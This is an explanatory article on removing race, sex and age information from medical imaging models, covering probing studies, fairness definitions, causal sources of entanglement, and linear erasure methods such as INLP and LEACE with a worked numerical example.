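# Removing sensitive attributes from AI models when they carry task-relevant information

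## Sensitive attributes, tasks and how they become entangled

Attribute erasure means changing an AI model so that a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or age, no longer shows in the numbers the model computes. Developers do this for fairness or privacy, because models pick up such characteristics even when they aren't trained to predict them. For example, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained a classifier to estimate from a chest X-ray how likely the patient is to have each of several conditions. They gave it about 76,000 scans with diagnoses, but not the patients' sex. They then froze the trained network and replaced its last layer with a new one, trained to predict sex from what the rest of the network computes. The new layer scored above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing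 and 1 is perfect.

X is the image, Y is the diagnosis that the model must predict (the task label), and A is the patient's sex (the sensitive attribute). The network turns X into a list of numbers R, 1,024 in this case, called the image's representation or embedding. Its last layer makes a prediction from a weighted sum of these numbers. A probe is a small model that predicts A from R. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum, as the new layer did, while a nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network. If a probe predicts A better than chance, R encodes A. The 0.90 is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a score ranks a random positive case (say, a woman) above a random negative one. Erasure changes R so that no probe of some stated class can predict A from it.

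Models often encode sensitive attributes. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found age, race and sex in the representations of disease models for chest, eye and skin images. How much a model can encode depends on the kind of image. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025), classifiers trained to predict sex reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, 0.72 on skin images and 0.64 on photographs of the back of the eye. Classifiers could also predict from chest X-rays whether a patient was White (0.94 to 0.95). But *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that simple measurements such as body-mass index barely predict race.

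### Encoding an attribute and using it

A model must encode an attribute to use it, but a high probe score does not show that the model's diagnoses depend on that attribute. Glocker and colleagues ran the same test on a network trained on everyday photographs, not medical images, and its AUROC for sex was also above 0.90. For race, the photograph network scored 0.77 to 0.79 depending on the group, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 for the disease classifier, and even a network with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. The photograph network cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis, because it had never learned to diagnose.

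A model uses a sensitive attribute A only if removing the information about A would change its predictions, so its representation R can encode A without the model using it. For example, the last layer computes a disease score w · R, a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in R, while a linear probe for sex computes a different weighted sum, v · R. If the average representations of men and women differ only in directions to which w gives no weight, the probe can separate the sexes easily, even though the average disease score is the same for both.

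In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured use in roughly that way. They took the representations that six pretrained image models produce for chest X-rays, subtracted the part that a linear model can predict from a given attribute, retrained the disease classifier and recorded how far its AUROC fell. Linear probes predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.942, yet removing it lowered the classifier's AUROC by less than 0.001. For race (Black versus White), the probes averaged 0.83 and the fall was 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, at 0.774, but removing it caused a fall of 0.018, the largest of all 24 attributes. The strength of the association between the attribute and the finding in patient records predicted the fall better than probe performance did, and explained about half of the variation. These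 figures cover only linear use, and a nonlinear probe could still predict sex at 0.97 after the subtraction. But when the researchers repeated the removal with a nonlinear method on five of the attributes, the ranking did not change.

A model's use of a sensitive attribute becomes a fault when the attribute serves as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the condition and may fail elsewhere. For example, *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes COVID-19 and pneumonia models that had learned to recognise which institution an X-ray came from, which helps only as long as some institutions have more of the sick patients. Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, look for shortcuts by measuring encoding and fairness separately and testing whether they are correlated. Pal, Chellappa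 and Umair (2025), in *Encoding of Demographic and Anatomical Information*, looked for traces of age and sex in a classifier that detects thickened heart muscle, but they treated encoding as a good sign because it would confirm that the classifier had stayed in line with clinically relevant attributes.

### Three ways to compare groups

"Fair" has several meanings in this literature, and they conflict whenever groups differ in prevalence (the share of a group that has the condition). The invented counts below are for a model that flags patients as ill.

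| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Ill | 50 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Ill and missed | 10 | 4 |
| Healthy but flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Healthy and cleared | 40 | 64 |
| All flagged | 50 | 32 |

Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. The model satisfies this because it flags 80% of the ill in both groups (40 of 50 and 16 of 20) and 20% of the healthy (10 of 50 and 16 of 80). Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group. The model fails this because it flags 50% of Group 1 and 32% of Group 2. Calibration by group requires predicted risks to match actual rates within each group, so that, for example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk are ill. If the model gave every flagged patient a risk of 80%, that figure would be right for Group 1, where 40 of the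 50 flagged patients are ill, but far too high for Group 2, where 16 of 32 are.

A perfect classifier would flag 50 people in Group 1 and 20 in Group 2. It would meet equalized odds and calibration but break demographic parity, so forcing parity on this population means adding mistakes. This matters for erasure because researchers first trained models to drop sensitive information in order to enforce demographic parity, as *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2024) recounts. If the representation R has the same distribution in every group (marginal invariance, or R independent of A), then so does any prediction computed from R, which gives demographic parity. A milder version requires the same distribution only among people with the same label (class-conditional invariance, or R independent of A given Y) and yields equalized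 odds instead.

### How an attribute and a task become connected

How much erasing A harms task performance depends on why A predicts Y. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) use a causal scheme that divides the image into features that the disease causes, X_Z, and features that the attribute causes, X_A. Z is the disease, which is not directly observed, and Y is the recorded diagnosis. Jones and colleagues count the dataset as unbiased if X_A adds no information about Y once X_Z is known, so that P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z). In that case, using A would not help a well-trained model. A causal path from A to Z, to X_Z or to Y breaks this condition.

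Prevalence differs between groups when there is a path from A to Z. Age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease for biological reasons, so a model that predicts patients' outcomes from brain scans ought to take age into account. Jones and colleagues compare this with a social link in a skin-lesion dataset, where race predicts the biopsy result because racial groups differ in their access to dermatology clinics and only people who reach a clinic enter the data. The explanation is seldom this clear in real datasets. In CheXpert, the public dataset that Glocker and colleagues used, fluid around the lungs appears in 41% of White patients' scans and 33% of Black patients'. But the Black patients are five to eight years younger on average than the White and Asian patients, which may account for some of the gap.

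Groups can also differ in how the same disease presents, which is a path from A to X_Z. The cause can be biological, as when breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs. The scheme's example of a social cause is an ultrasound dataset in which patients from different places arrive at different stages of a disease because local referral policies differ. A model trained on this dataset would learn to associate traces of each location's scanner with a particular appearance of the disease. Jones and colleagues doubt that this can be fixed in general without collecting better data.

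Entanglement can also come from labelling, the path from A to Y. Jones and colleagues imagine a language model that labels X-rays from radiologists' reports and does so better in English than in Spanish because of how the dataset was built. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example with a more social cause. It compares Black and White emergency patients at two US hospitals, matched on age, sex, complaint and urgency. At the Boston hospital, 61.3% of the Black patients had a blood count against 63.0% of the White patients, and 9.5% against 10.3% had a blood culture. Developers often label untested patients as negative, so a patient with an untested infection can be recorded as healthy in the training data. The gaps are small, and Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test, which is a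 heart test. Chang and colleagues did not train a model to measure the effect of these gaps.

Jones and Glocker ran that kind of experiment with a much larger distortion. In eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, they relabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy. Where classifiers could tell the groups apart only poorly (AUROC below 0.9), they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy the easier it was to recognise. A model that can separate the groups can learn a second, wrong rule for the mislabelled group, whereas one that cannot has to apply a single rule to everybody, and that rule mostly follows the correct labels. This is probably the best argument for erasure on grounds of accuracy, but it depends on the labels being wrong.

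The way staff take the images adds another connection, which fits the scheme partly under presentation and partly under X_A. Most chest X-rays of patients who can stand are posteroanterior (PA), with the beam passing from back to front. Patients too ill to stand usually get an anteroposterior (AP) image, with the beam passing from front to back, which puts the heart farther from the detector and enlarges its outline. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (Yayan, 2026) found that, among 112,104 X-rays, AP images had 3.27 times the odds of showing consolidation (airspaces filled with fluid or other material) and 1.19 times the odds of showing an enlarged heart, after adjusting for age and sex. Yayan could not separate the effect of projection from the effect of patients being sicker. Projection can also correlate with race. In one dataset reported in *Using generative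 AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), 75.9% of White patients' images were AP, compared with 68.9% of Black patients' images. A model could learn a link between race and disease from such data through projection alone.

Jones and colleagues advise imagining an unbiased setting in which the model will work and asking whether the path would still exist there. If so, it is probably fair and the model should use it. Otherwise the model should ignore it. This cannot be determined from the data alone. The Alzheimer's and skin-lesion datasets would show the same statistical pattern, a group with more recorded disease, and distinguishing them requires outside knowledge of medicine and of the clinics. A method that erases A treats both datasets the same way. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues prove that if the data in use resemble the training data, such a method cannot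 remove information the model would have used without reducing accuracy.

### Race and sex

Race is a social category that can predict disease without causing it biologically. Differences in care are one reason, and biased instruments are another. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* lists a study in which Black and Hispanic patients had fewer prostate MRI scans after a raised blood marker for prostate cancer, so an archive of scans will give an inaccurate picture of who has the disease. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, give racially biased readings, according to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*.

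Race also correlates with ancestry, which can carry a biological signal. *Biomarkers in axial spondyloarthritis diagnosis* reports that the gene variant HLA-B27, which doctors use to help diagnose an inflammatory disease of the spine, occurs in about 15% of Northern Europeans, 2% of African Americans and 1% of Japanese people. Race matters here only as a rough proxy for the variant, so a genetic test would make it unnecessary.

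Sex is more directly connected to the image, because rib cages and lung volumes differ between men and women. *Gender- and Age-Associated Variations in the Prevalence of Atelectasis, Effusion, and Nodules* notes that these differences influence what radiologists find on a chest X-ray. A model may therefore need some of the features that reveal sex in order to judge whether a chest is normal. Race and sex are also not independent in practice, so erasing one can disturb the other. In MIMIC-CXR, a large Boston dataset, Glocker and colleagues found that women account for 60% of Black patients' scans and 43% of White patients'.

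### Fairness and privacy as separate motives

The fairness motive concerns how the model affects people. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, worry most about underdiagnosis, when a model wrongly calls a patient healthy and the patient goes without treatment. Testing for it requires comparing errors across groups, which a probe score cannot replace. The privacy motive concerns what someone with access to R or the model can learn. If the secret is the attribute, the test is the strongest probe an attacker could train. If the secret is that a patient's record was in the training data, the test is a membership inference attack, which tries to identify the patients whose records were used.

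Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, applied both kinds of test to the same models. They used a linear method to erase sex, race and age from the representations of two medical image models, then trained small disease classifiers on the result. Before erasure, the underdiagnosis rate for patients under 40 was higher than that of the largest age group by 16.7 percentage points with the first model and 13.6 with the second. Erasure cut these gaps to 5.4 and 10.1 points. Membership attacks worked as well after erasure as before, with AUROCs of 0.698 before and 0.700 after for the first model, and 0.907 and 0.913 for the second. A nonlinear probe could still recover sex from the second model's representations at 0.994, so erasure barely protected the privacy of that attribute. The fairness result is a little uncertain because it rests on three training runs per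 model and the erasure was fitted partly to the test patients. With the first model, erasure also moved the underdiagnosis rate for patients aged 80 and over from 2.7 points below the largest group's to 3.5 points above it.

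## Where the race and sex signal in medical images comes from

Whether developers can safely remove race or sex from a model depends partly on which image features reveal it. If a model infers race from exposure settings, it can lose that signal without losing medical information. Removing sex is riskier if the model infers it from chest width, because doctors judge heart size relative to chest width. Researchers have plausible anatomical explanations for how models recognise sex and age, but they can't yet explain how models recognise race in X-rays.

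### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from nine datasets, including chest, neck and hand X-rays, chest CT scans and mammograms. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. The X-ray models also worked on images from other hospitals. Radiologists generally can't do this. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, three radiologists labelled the sex, age and race of 480 patients from their chest X-rays alone, and a linear probe on a pretrained model's representations did better than the radiologists.

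Models may detect race in medical images through differences in build or illness between racial groups. *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the study by Gichoya and colleagues, shows that body-mass index and breast density both vary with race. To check whether such differences are large enough to explain the models' predictions, the researchers predicted race from them directly, without the images.

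| What the model received | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| X-ray | 0.91 to 0.99 |

If a model recognised race only by estimating one of these quantities, it should do no better than a model given the quantity itself, so the recorded factors explain little of the X-ray result. The image models also reached 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body-mass index, and they did about as well on X-rays with no abnormal finding as on the rest. The argument is incomplete because body-mass index doesn't capture where a person's fat, muscle and bone lie, which an X-ray shows, and nobody can run this check on something the hospital didn't record. Gichoya and colleagues accept that some combination of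 these and other features could be part of the answer.

The researchers then altered the images to find out where the signal sits. Removing fine detail lowered performance only once the images were badly blurred, and performance stayed high when only fine detail remained, even when a person could no longer make out any anatomy. The models still recognised Black patients with an AUC of 0.945 to 0.960 after the researchers removed bone density information, which had seemed a likely source because bone density differs on average between Black and White patients. The researchers also divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares. Deleting any one square had little effect, and in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole image.

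So a developer could not remove the signal by cutting out one part of the X-ray. The signal may not depend on anatomical shapes at all. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model predicted race using only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. Such a count preserves the image's brightness and contrast but discards its structure. Exposure settings or differences in tissue could explain this result, and the two explanations would have quite different implications for erasure.

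### Race in heart ultrasound

In heart ultrasound, race prediction is much weaker and seems to rely largely on other attributes. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained models on about 100,000 ultrasound videos from Stanford and tested them on videos from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles. For sex, the AUROC was 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. The average error for age rose from 7.4 years to 9.3. For race, the AUROC was 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford, depending on the group, and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. When they instead trained on Cedars-Sinai videos of the same view of the heart, the AUROC was 0.54 to 0.60 for race and 0.84 for sex.

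They then showed that a model can appear to recognise race when it is recognising sex or age. They built datasets in which a growing share of the White patients were men and a growing share of the other patients were women. With the sexes balanced, the model could barely distinguish White from non-White patients (AUROC 0.57). As the imbalance approached 100%, the AUROC rose to about 0.84, roughly what such a model achieves when predicting sex. By then, the model could get most answers right by labelling male hearts as White. An imbalance in age similarly raised the AUROC to 0.85. Changing the racial mix hardly affected the prediction of sex or age.

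Real hospital data contain weaker imbalances of this kind. At Cedars-Sinai, for example, chronic kidney disease appeared in 41% of Black patients' records and 25% of White patients' records. A simple model given only a list of each patient's other illnesses scored 0.62 at separating White from non-White patients, slightly higher than the ultrasound model's 0.59. This comparison slightly overstates the case for confounding, because the ultrasound model reached 0.71 when it combined four views of the heart.

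The ultrasound finding doesn't overturn the X-ray result. In ultrasound, the recorded confounders predict race about as well as a single view does, whereas in X-rays they reach at most 0.65 and the images exceed 0.95. Duffy and colleagues decline to extend their conclusion to other kinds of image. They suggest that predictions of sex and age should transfer between hospitals when predictions of race don't because the heart's structure differs by sex and changes with age, while the standard ultrasound measurements hardly vary by race.

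### Sex, age and race in tissue slides

Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, looked for the same attributes in microscope images of tissue. They trained a separate model for each attribute in each of 25 organs, using 1.3 million stained slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai health system in New York. The mean AUROC was 0.828 for sex, 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for race, but results varied widely by organ. The AUROC reached 0.970 for sex in stomach tissue and 0.793 for race in skin, while in the pancreas it was only 0.594 for sex and 0.526 for race.

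Slides can reveal a patient's group through the laboratory that prepared them. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection from many hospitals, slides carry visual traces of the hospital that sent them, and the hospitals serve different populations. Mount Sinai stains and scans its routine slides centrally, so this is less likely there, but Chen and colleagues haven't tested their models on another health system.

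A model might also infer race, sex or age from the patient's diagnosis. For example, patients aged 20 to 34 made up 30% of the cases in a cluster of benign breast lumps but only 10% of breast cases overall. To test whether models do this, Chen and colleagues grouped patients with similar diagnoses and measured the AUROC within each group. On average, it fell by about 0.01 for sex and race and 0.02 for age. Broad differences in diagnosis therefore account for little of the signal, although the grouping relied on the wording of pathology reports and will have missed finer differences in disease.

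The remaining signal could come from biology or medical practice. For race in skin images, pigment in the outer layer is an obvious possible source, and an earlier study by the same group traced part of the signal to that layer. But doctors also biopsy psoriasis at different rates in different racial groups, and the samples may come from different parts of the body. A signal from pigment would appear at any hospital, but one from biopsy practices might not. Chen and colleagues collected these explanations with the help of a language model that searched the literature, and they present them as hypotheses to test.

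### Blocking a suspected route

A more direct way to study the signal is to block one possible source and see what changes. For race in X-rays, a leading candidate is how staff take the image. According to Sutariya and Petersen, Lotter (2024) found that technical parameters such as view position contribute heavily to a model's ability to detect race. The title of Lotter's paper states that mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias. The result on view position is consistent with the finding that the share of AP images differs between Black and White patients in some datasets. It seems to conflict with the result from Gichoya and colleagues that models still recognised race when all their training images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. The two results can both be right, because a single hospital still takes images from different positions and at different exposures.

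Sutariya and Petersen tried to block the signal by editing the image before the model received it. One edit blacked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, another cropped the image to a rectangle around the lungs, and a third evened out the local contrast. They trained disease classifiers on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, froze them, and trained a new layer to predict race. They tested the race predictions on held-out MIMIC-CXR images and on CheXpert, which comes from a different hospital and wasn't used in training. On MIMIC-CXR, none of the edits changed the AUROC for race by more than 0.01 from its starting value of 0.639. On CheXpert, blacking out lowered the AUROC for race from 0.623 to 0.566, but it also lowered the AUROC for diagnosis from 0.742 to 0.696. Cropping lowered the AUROC for race to 0.593 and left the one for diagnosis almost unchanged at 0.738.

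Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping on this basis, but the evidence that it improves fairness is weak. Cropping narrowed the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups on CheXpert from 0.078 to 0.068, but widened it slightly on MIMIC-CXR, from 0.033 to 0.035. The contrast adjustment narrowed the CheXpert gap almost as much, to 0.071, without reducing the race signal at all. The changes in the gap therefore don't seem to have come from the amount of racial information in the representation.

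In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) distorted the images much more heavily. They rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their original size and bent them as a fisheye lens would. For models trained and tested on these images, the AUROC for recognising Black patients fell from 0.954 to 0.826 and for Asian patients from 0.937 to 0.712. Age also became harder to predict. The AUROC for sex barely changed, from 0.992 to 0.986. This suggests that the sex signal in chest X-rays doesn't depend on the exact size, angle or outline of the body, and that a developer would have to ruin the image to hide it. In brain scans, milder distortions lowered the AUROC for sex from 0.856 to 0.555, which is close to chance, but with only 272 patients the model may have failed to learn a harder task.

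Wang and colleagues also report that training on distorted X-rays reduced the differences in diagnostic error rate between racial groups by 5%, between age groups by 14% and between the sexes by 22%. The absolute changes were small. The racial gap went from 0.055 to 0.052, with intervals of 0.010 to 0.100 before and 0.007 to 0.097 after. The sex gap went from 0.027 to 0.021, and both of its intervals include zero. The distortions hid race far better than sex, so if hiding an attribute narrowed its gap, the racial gap should have shrunk more. It shrank less, but the intervals are so wide that neither change means much.

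Breast tissue absorbs X-rays, so the lungs behind it may be underexposed and harder to read, which could explain the gap in diagnostic accuracy between the sexes. To test this, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, cropped the lower two fifths off every chest X-ray, leaving only the part above the breasts, and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy dropped slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained.

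Other results in the study also suggest that anatomy is not the main cause of the accuracy gap. Weng and colleagues trained classifiers for collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on all-male, mixed and all-female data from two public collections. On the NIH collection, the classifiers did better on men, even when trained only on women. On CheXpert the pattern reversed. When the researchers trained on one collection and tested on the other, large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images. If breast tissue were the main cause, the classifiers should do worse on women in both collections. Weng and colleagues attribute the gap to something specific to each dataset, perhaps wrong labels or differences in image quality, but they haven't identified what. The experiment measured only the accuracy gap, not how much breast tissue helps a model to recognise sex.

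### Whether disease models use the signal

Even a signal with a known source matters for diagnosis only if the disease model uses it. A successful probe can't show whether it does, as Glocker and colleagues found with their network trained on everyday photographs. They found the same with a disease model trained only on White patients. A new last layer could predict race from this model's representations as accurately as from those of the model trained on all patients, even though the first model's training data included only one racial group.

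Glocker and colleagues therefore tried other tests, including training a single network to predict disease, sex and race together. If race or sex helped with diagnosis, the extra training might have improved it, but the AUROC for disease stayed about the same. This is weak evidence that they don't help, because an ordinary disease model might already have extracted whatever it needed. The combined network's internal representations are more informative. Glocker and colleagues looked for the directions along which these vary most. Sex dominated the first direction, disease showed best in the second, and race appeared mainly in the third and fourth. These directions are at right angles to each other, so a disease score can depend on the second without depending on the others. In the ordinary disease model, they saw no obvious pattern by sex or race, though younger patients clustered with the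 healthy ones. Statistical tests did find some differences between racial groups in the model's disease scores, so the results don't rule out weak use of race.

Measured performance gaps between racial groups also depend on which patients are in the test set. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* had raised the concern that models wrongly call patients from under-served groups healthy more often. Glocker and colleagues set a threshold so that their models made this mistake on 20% of all patients with a finding. For Black patients, the rate was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. When they resampled the test data so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease prevalence, these rates fell to 20% and 21%, so much of the gap came from the makeup of the test set. A gap in detecting fluid around the lungs remained. In CheXpert, the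 model detected 71% of Black patients' cases and 77% of White patients' cases before resampling, and 72% and 78% after. A model trained on MIMIC-CXR had a similar gap on the same patients. Nobody has explained this gap, though Glocker and colleagues suspect that wrong labels, which resampling can't correct, contribute to such gaps.

These results come from models trained to detect disease. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* compared such a model with a foundation model, which learns general features from a large collection of images before it is adapted to a task. On the same CheXpert patients, the foundation model's main directions of variation separated the sexes and the racial groups more clearly than the disease model's did. A classifier built on the foundation model would therefore be able to use demographic information more easily.

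Age is the clearest case of an attribute that models both encode and use. When Kim and colleagues subtracted the linear trace of age from six pretrained models, the AUROC for chest findings fell by 0.012 on average, far more than when they did the same for race or sex. This is probably because older patients are ill more often, so age helps a model predict who is ill. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) also found that erasing sex and age from chest X-ray models lowered their accuracy, but most of the loss disappeared when the comparison used patients matched for age, among whom age no longer helps to predict illness.

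In Kim and colleagues' data, removing race hardly changed the models' predictions, yet diagnostic AUROC differed by 0.069 on average between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups. In the six models on which they tested removal, subtracting race narrowed this gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Subtracting heart failure and atrial fibrillation, two heart conditions associated with race, widened it to 0.079, because the classifier lost useful information and its performance fell more for some groups than for others. Part of the gap may be noise, since the best and worst of four groups will differ somewhat by chance and the smaller groups have few patients. Averaged over all findings, the four groups' AUROCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767. Kim and colleagues think the rest of the gap reflects differences in how common the findings are and how they look in each group.

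*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, by contrast, links stronger encoding to larger fairness gaps. The two studies may disagree partly because they used different models. Kim and colleagues froze their networks and trained only a linear classifier on top to predict the diagnoses. Developers usually train the whole network, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether race and sex would then matter as little to the predictions.

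## Linear erasure and its cost to the task

Kim and colleagues mainly used a linear method to remove race from chest X-ray models, and found that diagnostic performance hardly fell. Linear erasure edits the representation R so that no linear probe can predict the attribute A from it. The edit is a matrix multiplication, usually with a constant added, so developers can apply it to someone else's model without changing the weights. It harms the task when the parts of R that reveal A also help predict the label Y, and the harm tends to grow with the association between A and Y.

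### Iterative nullspace projection

A linear probe computes a weighted sum, v · R, whose weights v define a direction in the space of representations. Its output depends only on how far R lies along that direction. If v has length 1, a developer can remove this component by replacing R with R − (v · R)v. The weighted sum is then zero for every patient, so the probe can no longer distinguish between patients. The vectors R for which v · R = 0 form the probe's nullspace, and the replacement projects R onto it.

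Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this step into a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). After one projection, a new probe trained on the edited R can often still predict A from another direction. INLP therefore trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats on what remains until no linear probe beats always guessing the larger group. For a binary attribute, each round removes one dimension of R. After the final round, the developer retrains the model's last layer on the edited R. In a test on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, 35 rounds lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%.

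To see how the link between A and Y affects how much erasure hurts task performance, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell happy tweets from sad ones. Half of the tweets were in African American English and half in Standard American English, with dialect standing in for the writer's race. They kept this split and changed only the share of happy tweets that were in African American English.

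| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before INLP | Accuracy after | Gap in true positive rate before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

At 80%, accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.67 partly because the classifier can no longer use race as a clue, which had probably raised its accuracy from 0.76 to 0.84. But 0.67 is well below 0.76, so INLP also seems to have removed information about sentiment itself.

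Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that hiding gender across a whole dataset can leave it readable within one profession, such as nursing. They therefore trained each probe in the tweet experiment on tweets with a single, randomly chosen label.

Much of INLP's damage comes from removing more directions than necessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only one direction, the difference between the average representations of the two gender groups. This hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed other relationships between words less. INLP still did better on one test of stereotyped word associations.

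### LEACE and the smallest edit

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* why removing one direction is enough for a binary attribute. They showed that R is linearly guarded, meaning no linear predictor of A beats a constant guess, exactly when every group has the same average representation. An equivalent condition is that every number in R has zero covariance with A, where covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together.

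One half of the proof starts with any linear predictor of A and replaces each person's representation with their group's average. Because the predictor is linear, everyone in a group then gets that group's average prediction. With a convex loss function, such as squared error, this replacement can't increase the loss. If the groups have the same average representation, everyone gets the same prediction, so the original predictor was no better than a constant.

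Many edits satisfy this condition, because they must all remove the difference between the averages but can move individual points to different places. Belrose and colleagues give an example with two numbers. The first, r1, is +1 or −1 at random, independently of A. The second, r2, equals r1 + A, with A also coded as +1 or −1. An ordinary perpendicular projection hides A by setting r2 to zero, which changes the representation by a mean squared distance of 2. Setting r2 equal to r1 hides A just as well, and the distance is only 1. This edit is an oblique projection, which moves points at a slant to the line they land on.

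LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) finds the best oblique projection for any dataset:

r(R) = R − W⁺PW(R − E[R])

LEACE first centres R by subtracting E[R], the average representation over everybody. W then whitens the centred data, which means rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened data covary with A, and W⁺ converts that part back to the original scale. LEACE then subtracts the result from R.

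For a binary attribute, the subtracted part always lies along the line between the two groups' averages. Its size depends on what a linear regression predicts for A from that person's R. If A is sex, R changes a lot for an X-ray with a strongly female prediction and hardly at all for one with a middling prediction. The developer needs patients' sex to fit the formula, but not to apply it to new patients.

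LEACE's second guarantee is that, among all edits that achieve linear guardedness by multiplying the representations by a matrix and adding a constant, it makes the smallest change, measured by the mean squared distance between the old and new representations. The same edit is the smallest under ordinary distance and under a family of other distance measures.

LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the information partly readable, while LEACE removed 17. They also erased this information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a larger language model. Its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE, and to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal (SAL), a perpendicular method that skips the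 whitening. But a slanted projection can lengthen vectors, and in some layers they grew until the model failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with the perpendicular projection.

Even with linear guardedness, a nonlinear probe can often recover A. The group averages are also exactly equal only in the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimation error leaves a linear trace of A in new data, and that this trace is larger when R is long relative to the number of people in the fitting data. Equal averages also do not guarantee full demographic parity. A linear disease score will have the same average in both groups, but the share of patients above a given threshold can still differ.

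### A worked example of the cost

Even the smallest possible change to R can harm performance on the task, because the LEACE formula does not use Y. Suppose that half of all patients are ill (Y = 1) and half belong to group A = 1. Illness is much more common in that group, with P(Y=1 | A=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | A=0) = 0.2. The representation has two coordinates: x1 is Y plus random noise, and x2 is A plus independent noise of the same size.

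Deleting x2 alone would not erase A, since x1 also predicts A because ill patients mostly belong to group 1. The average of x1 is 0.8 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0. The groups' averages therefore differ by 0.6 on x1 and by 1 on x2, and LEACE has to remove the direction of that difference. Moving a point along this direction adds 0.6 to x1 for every 1 it adds to x2, so x1 − 0.6·x2 stays the same and is the only combination that LEACE leaves.

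| Patients | Share of all patients | Average of x1 | Average of x1 − 0.6·x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, A = 1 | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ill, A = 0 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy, A = 1 | 10% | 0 | −0.6 |
| Healthy, A = 0 | 40% | 0 | 0 |

The average is now 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.2 in group 1 and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 in group 0. A linear probe for A can therefore do no better than a constant guess.

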